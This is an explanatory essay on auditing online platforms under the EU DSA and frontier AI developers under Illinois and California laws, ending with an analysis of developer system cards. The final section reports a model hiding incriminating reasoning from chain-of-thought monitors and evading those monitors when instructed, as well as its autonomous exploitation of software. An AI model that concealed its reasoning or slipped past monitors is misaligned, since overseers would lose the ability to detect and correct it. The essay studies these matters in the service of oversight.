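Finally, the auditor judges whether the errors are material. One exception in 40 is 2.5 per cent, below the 5 per cent threshold, so the platform would probably pass. With three exceptions, or 7.5 per cent, it would probably fail. The cause also matters, because one exception from a fault that exposed every 13-year-old for a month could be more serious than three isolated errors.

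### What a clean sample can prove

A sample of 25 without an exception is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true exception rate is *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen item is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 are correct is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

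If about 11 per cent of the advertisements broke the rule, one auditor in 20 would still draw a sample with no violations. On a platform that shows teenagers ten million advertisements a day, that rate would mean more than a million violations a day. The same method gives the limits for other samples, if the auditor chooses the items at random from a much larger population.

| Items tested | Exceptions found | Highest exception rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
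|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 40 | 1 | 11% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

EY's extension to 40 items makes sense on these figures, because one exception in 40 leaves about the same uncertainty as none in 25. But neither sample is enough on its own to show that the true exception rate is below a 5 per cent threshold, which would take 59 clean items. The uncertainty is greater for groups within the sample. If an auditor splits 25 items evenly among five languages, the true rate in any one language could be as high as 45 per cent even if all five of its items are clean.

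Auditors can reply that the sample is only part of their evidence. If the code applies the same rule to every teenage account, inspecting the code and confirming a few results may reveal more than hundreds of random checks. This is a good argument for software that stays the same all year, but recommendation and advertising systems change constantly, and a sample from March provides little evidence about a version released in June. KPMG, which audited TikTok, acknowledged that it could not determine whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system.

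The Commission's rules require auditors to justify their sample sizes in the report, partly so that others can reproduce the procedure. Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY explained its sample sizes. Deloitte referred to mathematical models for setting sample sizes without naming them, and KPMG gave less detail than EY.

### Two rounds of results

The first reports were due by 28 November 2024. All 19 services except Wikipedia received a negative opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. The second round of reports appeared in late November and early December 2025, and a third is due in late 2026. KPMG, which audits some of these companies, counted 23 services in the second round. Nineteen received a negative opinion, the live-streaming site Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall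 opinion because the Commission was investigating their compliance with so many of their duties. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to be audited but had published no report by December 2025.

These opinions look worse than the conclusions on individual duties. KPMG (2026) reports that positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the rounds and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The rest were positive with comments. These three shares add up to 100 per cent in each round, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, the statistics would improve when an auditor reached no conclusion on a duty that failed the year before, even if the company had changed nothing.

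Companies failed most often on terms and conditions, the procedure for users to report illegal content, and transparency reports. In the second round of audits, duties on content moderation drew the most negative conclusions. Most of these duties are fairly concrete. An auditor can check whether a transparency report is complete and count how many user notices received a reply on time.

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk had no settled benchmarks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 audit reports for the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam. Most auditors still reached a conclusion on these duties, usually a positive one, after checking whether the company had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google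 Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not identify any feature that should have had one.

When auditors did decline to conclude, it was usually because the Commission was already investigating the duty in question. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases to withhold judgement on such duties, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on systemic risk because of ongoing Commission investigations. The coalition's reason is respectable, but withholding judgement leaves readers without an independent opinion on duties that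 the regulator already suspects have been breached.

Auditors' agreement can be doubtful even when a duty is clearly worded. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms popular with influencers. Every auditor found the platform it audited compliant with a duty on labelling paid content, but the auditors understood the duty differently and checked it with different degrees of rigour.

### The auditors of X and the Commission's fine

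A regulator's findings can be used to check an auditor's work. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, in its first such decision under the DSA. It objected to the misleading design of X's paid blue checkmark, the poor quality of X's public archive of advertisements and the obstacles X created for researchers seeking public data. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, so auditors had examined X twice in the meantime.

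X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the coalition's advice and gave conclusions on duties under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendations, advertising and content moderation. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the document. These findings cannot be checked against the fine, because the fine concerned transparency duties and the Commission's inquiry into systemic risk was still open at the time.

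X did not follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with the auditor. It then hired BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO's report came out in late November 2025, days before the Commission fined X. According to Albert, BDO gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating X. The newest audit therefore had no conclusions to compare with the Commission's decision on the duties for which it fined X.

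The audits worked poorly as an early warning in this case, although the fine alone does not show that either auditor did bad work. The Commission can demand documents, spend two years on a few duties and settle what the law means, while an auditor has less than a year to cover every duty. The audits would be more useful if auditors had to publish the facts they found on a disputed duty, such as how many researchers' requests X had refused, even when they left the legal conclusion to the Commission.

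### What outsiders can repeat

Researchers cannot repeat these audits from the published reports because the detailed procedures are often in confidential annexes. Solarova and colleagues could study only what auditors said they had done. A company may also look worse because its auditor was candid. They found that where KPMG admitted it lacked evidence about TikTok, its conclusions were negative, while YouTube received positive conclusions based on claims without supporting statistics.

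Outsiders can, however, test some of the same systems. In one experiment that Solarova and colleagues describe, researchers set up TikTok accounts that never commented. TikTok still explained 34 per cent of its video recommendations to them with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok gave explanations would have missed that these were false.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to adopt the method, which they call algorithmic auditing. To check the ban on profiling minors, an auditor could create accounts that behave identically but give different ages, have them watch football videos, and see whether the teenage accounts start to receive football advertisements. Other researchers could repeat the experiment, but the results would depend on choices such as how long the accounts stay active, and platforms may change their systems in the meantime.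 The test also cannot show which data the platform used internally, so it works best when auditors also have access to code and logs.

### When the audited company pays

Critics object that a company can choose an auditor likely to be lenient, and that the auditor will want to be hired again. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and many of these firms already worked for the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. EY, for instance, was also auditing the annual accounts of Google's and Facebook's parent companies.

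The standard warning is Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work, and it could have lost both by issuing a hostile opinion. Its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and the scandal destroyed the firm. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required independent directors rather than managers to choose the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The DSA similarly restricts the other work auditors can do for the companies they audit, but it lets each company choose its auditor and creates no body to inspect auditors.

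Accountants reply that the company being audited has to supply the records anyway, and that charging it spares taxpayers the cost. They also argue that an audit firm's reputation is worth more than any single client, and that professional rules and the threat of lawsuits discourage favours. Companies paid for DSA audits that produced 18 negative opinions in the first round and 19 in the second, which is some evidence that they were not simply buying approval.

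But most of those failures concerned duties with fairly clear tests. On systemic risk, where auditors have the most discretion, only FTI gave negative conclusions, and X replaced it. Of the 19 companies with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert acknowledges that the DSA does not require companies to keep the same auditor, and that other EU rules require them to change from time to time. One case cannot prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor, but other audit firms will have noticed that X replaced FTI after its negative conclusions.

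The profession's other answer is the expectations gap, meaning that the public expects more of an audit than the auditor promises. A parent who reads that TikTok was audited on child protection may conclude that it is safe for children, but the auditor promised only a high degree of confidence about whether TikTok met certain legal duties over a certain period. Accounting researchers separate such unreasonable expectations from two other causes of disappointment, weak standards and poor work. Better explanations can correct the parent's mistake, but they are no remedy when the law provides no benchmark or an auditor relies on 25 items where 59 were needed, and in those cases the public's complaint is justified.

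Several reforms would make auditors' opinions less dependent on who pays them. For audits of frontier AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation and publicly funded audit bodies. The Commission already charges the audited platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. It could use part of such a fee to appoint auditors itself, although it would then have to make sure that they felt free to disagree with it.

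## Illinois and California: audits of frontier AI developers

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the companies that train the most powerful AI models. As in the EU's audits of online platforms, the company chooses and pays an auditor, who examines whether it obeyed the law. But the EU wrote the platforms' duties itself, however loosely, while the Illinois law, SB 315, requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework. California also requires a framework but not an audit, although in September 2026 it passed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how.

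*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

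### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework and an auditor, so a start-up with revenue of $100 million could train an equally powerful model without either. The start-up would still have to publish a short transparency report on release, with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

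The framework covers only "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The audit therefore doesn't cover harms such as software unfairly rejecting women's job applications.

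From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

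### What the auditor does and who sees the report

The duty to hire an auditor also begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The audit also covers the company's transparency reports, the summaries it must regularly send the state about risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in a different section of the Act.

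Illinois law makes the framework and the audit compulsory on the same day, so the first auditors may have little history to examine. Developers that already follow a framework under California's law should have at least some records. The Illinois Act does not specify which months an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules are looser than the EU's. Illinois doesn't limit how many years a firm may audit the same company, and it doesn't explicitly ban firms that recently sold the company other services. It also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance.

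The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, it may make the auditor read the materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make the audit harder to check. A second auditor normally retraces the first one's work from the file, and a file without copies of the key documents may not contain enough to do this. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the Act has no such rule for the test logs and messages the report is based on.

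The auditor states in the report whether the company has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements where applicable. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report includes the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and a description of their method and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

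Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redactions. The officials have a right to see the report on request, subject to the same redactions. However, the Act also exempts unredacted copies from freedom of information requests, which implies that officials may sometimes hold them.

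Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. A company violates the law if it fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework, but not merely by receiving a bad audit. The Attorney General could therefore use the auditor's list of deviations to start building a case.

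The Act lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that required companies to publish frameworks but not to have them audited would not qualify.

### California's framework law and its two audit laws

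California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover governance, safeguards, cybersecurity, alignment with national and international standards, and catastrophic risk from internal use. Before deploying a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and states what role, if any, outside evaluators played.

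*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind this. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The advocacy group ARI doubts that this verification will work. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the expert report on which California based the law. That report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

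California's two newer laws create a supply of auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. AB 1405 sets up a public register, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. A covered audit is one that examines the controls needed to comply with state law. According to the text published by CalMatters, an auditor must tell the state which standards it applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate or valid. It may not audit a system it helped to design or run, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on the subject of that audit for the same company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit.

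AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't examine and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to describe the information reviewed, but doesn't expressly require a list of what was missing. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company, but the law doesn't require the company to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help a later investigator.

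SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors. The state will designate some as "independent verification organisations" if they show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures used to assess them. These organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that bear on their independence. Under the final text, also published by CalMatters, no developer has to hire one, and the state's criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

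### What Executive Order N-9-26 changed

Nine days after signing the two audit laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to bring forward some of their deadlines. The order refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 required, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

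Newsom's order told state agencies to consult experts and recommend, by mid-November, whether the law should require outside verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It did not itself make audits compulsory. The agencies also had to consider a tested emergency shutdown mechanism, wider incident reporting, and placing verification organisations inside developers' offices.

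The recommendations, published on 18 November 2026, go well beyond the existing laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, and for companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Legislators would have to enact these proposals before an auditor could apply them.

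### How an audit may affect a lawsuit

California's legislators considered three options for how much a recently passed audit should count when an AI developer is sued over harm its model caused. For example, a hospital might sue after a model working without supervision broke into its computers.

An early draft of SB 813 made certification by a state-approved body an affirmative defence, so the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time of the injury. A later draft created a rebuttable presumption, so the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can weigh it along with the developer's logs, expert testimony and other evidence.

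A law firm writing on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, finds the exact meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Under the same wording, an audit could also count against the developer. If the auditor had warned that the model could bypass its network restrictions and the developer had released it anyway, the report could help the hospital.

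A California developer can avoid creating such a record by not commissioning an audit, much as some New York employers reportedly kept unfavourable bias audits to themselves. An Illinois developer will have to commission an audit. The Illinois Act gives private citizens no right to sue for breaches of its rules, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so a published list of deviations could become evidence in a negligence case, depending on the court.

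### When the company writes its own criterion

One developer might promise to run a specified set of biological weapons tests on every model, and to withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold. Another might promise to "consider biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards". An auditor would have to report a failure if the first developer skipped the tests once under pressure to release, but might find nothing wrong at the second if it held a short meeting about each model and released them all.

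The Illinois Act does little to prevent this, because it requires companies to describe their approach to each of the ten subjects but rarely defines an adequate one. It may encourage vague promises, since specific promises give a company more ways to incur a penalty. The EU's platform audits have a milder form of the same weakness. Platforms supply their own benchmarks, but auditors can compare those benchmarks with a duty that the platforms did not write.

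*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practice from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

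Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on how much risk the company would accept, a capability threshold at which it would pause development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework can't fault the company for exceeding a limit the framework doesn't contain. In principle, the lowest-scoring company could pass such an audit even if the highest-scoring one failed.

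The scores measure what companies had written, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. Criteria from older industries may also not suit AI. A nuclear engineer can use decades of records on similar pumps to estimate the chance that one will fail, but nobody has comparable records for a model released last month. A company that refuses to put a number on the risk from a new model may be admitting that it doesn't know. Lack of data is a weaker excuse for the missing pause thresholds, since a company can decide in advance which test results would make it pause, even if it cannot calculate the risk precisely.

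There is a reasonable argument for letting developers write the first version. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Legislators can compare published frameworks, and because companies must justify changes, they can't as easily drop a promise quietly. But this argument supports an interim arrangement. Once regulators have seen which practices work, they can make the better ones minimum requirements, which is roughly what California's November recommendations propose.

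### Checking one promise over a year

A promise that a developer writes for itself can still be worth auditing if it is definite. Suppose a developer states in its framework, "Before release, we test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon." An auditor would check whether the company designed a procedure that could fulfill this promise, put it into practice, and followed it all year.

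The auditor judges the design by reading the framework, the internal testing policy and the checklist that staff complete before a release. Definitions are important because if "new model" means only a model with a new name, the company could retrain an old one extensively and skip the test. The Illinois Act requires the developer to explain in its framework how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures, so the auditor can compare that explanation with the testing policy.

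The auditor also looks at who can stop a release. A policy that relies on the safety team sending an e-mail is easy to ignore in a hurry. A stronger control would be release software that blocks any model without a test record carrying the same digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so an old test record no longer matches.

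Next, the auditor follows a single release from beginning to end by opening the test log, comparing fingerprints, reading the sign-off and interviewing the person who ran the test. The auditor might also try to release an untested dummy model in a copy of the system to see whether the software blocks it. These checks show that the procedure existed and worked at least once.

To find out whether it worked all year, the auditor needs a complete list of releases. Records from the billing system or the servers that run the models are better than the safety team's list, which would leave out any model the team never heard about. The auditor then matches each release to a test, perhaps with the following results.

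| Release | Biological test | Released | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 February | 20 February | The fingerprints match |
| Model A, spring update | None | 11 May | Staff classed the update as minor |
| Model B | 2 September | 9 September | Engineers trained the model further on 5 September |
| Model B, small version | 14 November | 12 November | The test came two days after release |

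Only the first release clearly kept the promise. The small version of Model B clearly broke it, even if the late test found nothing alarming. Model B itself passed a test, but the company released a different version from the one it tested. Whether the spring update kept the promise depends on how the framework defines a new model and on whether the changes were minor.

The auditor can check all four releases and so avoid the sampling problems of Europe's platform audits. The auditor would have to sample if the promise covered something that happens thousands of times a day, such as screening users' requests for signs of weapons work.

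The auditor must then decide whether the company "substantially complied", which the Act does not define. One auditor might say yes because staff tested three of the four releases and corrected the late test within two days, while another might say no because only one release fully followed the framework. If the published report describes all four releases, readers can judge for themselves, but the company may redact some details.

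Even a perfect record would not show whether the test was any good. If the framework says only "test", ten easy questions might satisfy it, and a model with dangerous knowledge could pass because nobody tried hard to draw that knowledge out. The auditor can challenge a weak test if the framework or an outside standard specifies how difficult it must be. Otherwise, the auditor can mention the weakness in the recommendations, which the Act does not require the company to follow.

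### Choosing the reviewer and limiting the risks

Researchers had examined many of these choices before Illinois legislated. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation GovAI, considers how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its framework. It compares a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of six questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer uses, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place.

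Illinois requires access to technical expertise but lets the company choose an accounting firm, a specialist AI testing group or both as its reviewer. An accounting firm knows how to test controls and document evidence, but may not recognise a poorly designed biological test. A specialist testing group would recognise it, but may have less experience of checking whether a company's records are complete. Hiring both solves this, but costs more and lets more people see confidential material.

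The reviewer can use published documents, internal records, staff interviews and direct tests of the model. Relying on published documents creates no new security risk, but they mostly contain what the company chose to reveal. In the example above, the auditor needed internal records because no public document would have shown that engineers retrained Model B after its test. Direct access to the model might have helped the auditor judge the test's quality, but it wasn't needed to establish the dates.

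Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge costs, security risks and possible damage to the company's reputation, but think companies can partly reduce these by borrowing practices from other industries. The security risk is serious in this field because a careless auditor could leak details of a model's defences, or of the tests that reveal how it might help with a weapon. Illinois addresses this risk by allowing on-site inspection and limits on copying, although these limits also weaken the auditor's records.

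An audited company must pay the auditor and also give up some of its engineers' and safety staff's time. A company with revenue above $500 million can probably bear this, and the revenue threshold spares smaller developers. It would be worse if safety staff spent weeks preparing paperwork for an audit of trivial promises. Auditors could reduce this waste by using records the company needs anyway, such as automated test logs, and by spending most of their time on promises that would prevent serious harm.

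Company staff may be less candid with auditors if every minor slip becomes public, but outsiders can't judge the basis for a verdict if nothing else is published. The Illinois compromise is to publish the report with redactions, so its usefulness will depend heavily on how much companies remove and how often the Attorney General objects.

### What outsiders can check without access

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much outsiders can assess from public information. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, covering areas such as red teaming, security and public reporting. The researchers turned these into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent.

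The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies received zero. A company with excellent security would still have received zero if it had disclosed nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, so a zero does not necessarily mean that a company left its models unprotected.

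For the same reason, the average of 53 per cent measures how much evidence the public had, not the rate of compliance, and it depends on companies' openness as well as their conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. Other researchers can check the paper's scores against the same public documents, but nobody outside an Illinois audit will be able to check its findings in this way.

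The new laws will let outsiders check more than they can now, including whether an Illinois developer's framework covers all ten subjects, whether a developer published a transparency report by the day of release, and whether it justified a change to its framework. In the worked example, an outsider might notice that the spring update had no published test results, but only someone with access to internal records could discover that the company tested one version of Model B and released another.

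### Whether standards and auditors are ready

According to Citizen Portal's account of a legislative committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, "premature". It argued that the field lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors' quality, and feared that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The software industry group BSA (2025) also opposed an earlier draft of the bill, but supported the general aim of accountability.

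The final text requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that they may not exist. The Illinois reference to generally accepted auditing standards leaves a similar gap, because those standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and document it, but not how many biological tests a model needs or what score is too high.

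Supporters answered that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the same hearing that businesses could not function without audited financial statements, and called the bill a good first step. Audits could also build on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and on a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, both of which the Mondaq summary mentions. SB 813 lets the state accept earlier audits that meet the bill's requirements, and obliges the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

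Finding qualified auditors may be harder than obtaining documents. Developers might want to hire anyone who understands frontier safety well enough to audit it. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's emergency services office. These moves are not evidence of misconduct, but they show how small the field is and make AB 1405's lack of a waiting period after an audit look unwise.

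New York's experience supports both sides. Auditors there could start work before the profession was established, but they disagreed about a simple ratio. Frontier audits involve much harder judgements, so more disagreement is likely. But waiting for complete standards has a drawback, because auditors and regulators learn where standards are missing partly by attempting audits. In 2028, existing methods will probably be good enough for an Illinois auditor to determine whether a developer tested each model before release. But the auditor will have no agreed standard, and no clear instruction from the Act, for deciding whether the developer's danger threshold is low enough.

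## Developers' own red-team reports: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own danger thresholds and publish their reasoning when they release a model. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it judged to have reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. No auditor signed either assessment, and each company itself chose which dangers to test for and decided that the results allowed a release.

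### From a test to a verdict

A system card covers much more than red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has chapters on health advice, factual errors and protections for teenagers. The argument about a severe danger usually has six steps: the threat, the elicitation, the result, the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

OpenAI tested, for example, whether Astra could supply the practical laboratory skills a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. One test had 322 questions about virology experiments, many with images. Astra answered 55.78 per cent correctly, above the threshold of 31 per cent, which is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80 per cent of other experts. Astra also exceeded the threshold on two of three similar tests, so OpenAI treats it as "High" in biology, one level below Critical, and applies refusals, blocks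 and account bans. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting through, because it expects a weapon-maker to need tailored help over many steps.

The way refusals are scored can change whether a model's score reaches a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33 per cent, below the threshold of 80 per cent. But it had refused many of the questions, and someone who got past its refusals might have obtained the answers. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90 per cent, and published both figures. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Both methods are defensible, but their scores can't be compared directly.

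### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The two threats OpenAI considers are a criminal using Astra to attack such systems and Astra itself taking harmful action that nobody authorised.

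On 7 August, OpenAI first announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By the launch, it believed that Astra had them.

On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in browser software, Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a third benchmark, modelled on the software that isolates AI agents from other systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

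The best evidence comes from two long experiments on real software, one on a browser and one on the core of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also found a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

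Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may not contradict OpenAI's experiments, because the targets differed and Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Readers can't determine whether the results conflict, because OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect people still using unpatched versions.

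OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many", so going from two successful attacks to the Critical level is a judgement, though a cautious one. If Astra does not belong at that level, some customers will face unnecessary restrictions, whereas wrongly leaving it below the threshold could have given criminals access to dangerous abilities.

Deciding that the safeguards are good enough carries more risk. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added monitors that can intervene while it works, and encrypted the stored versions of the model. Before launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. The card summarises these measures for the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership received a fuller internal report and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

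OpenAI acknowledges that some risk remains. Its monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Astra controls this text better than Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

### Opus 5.5 and the thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

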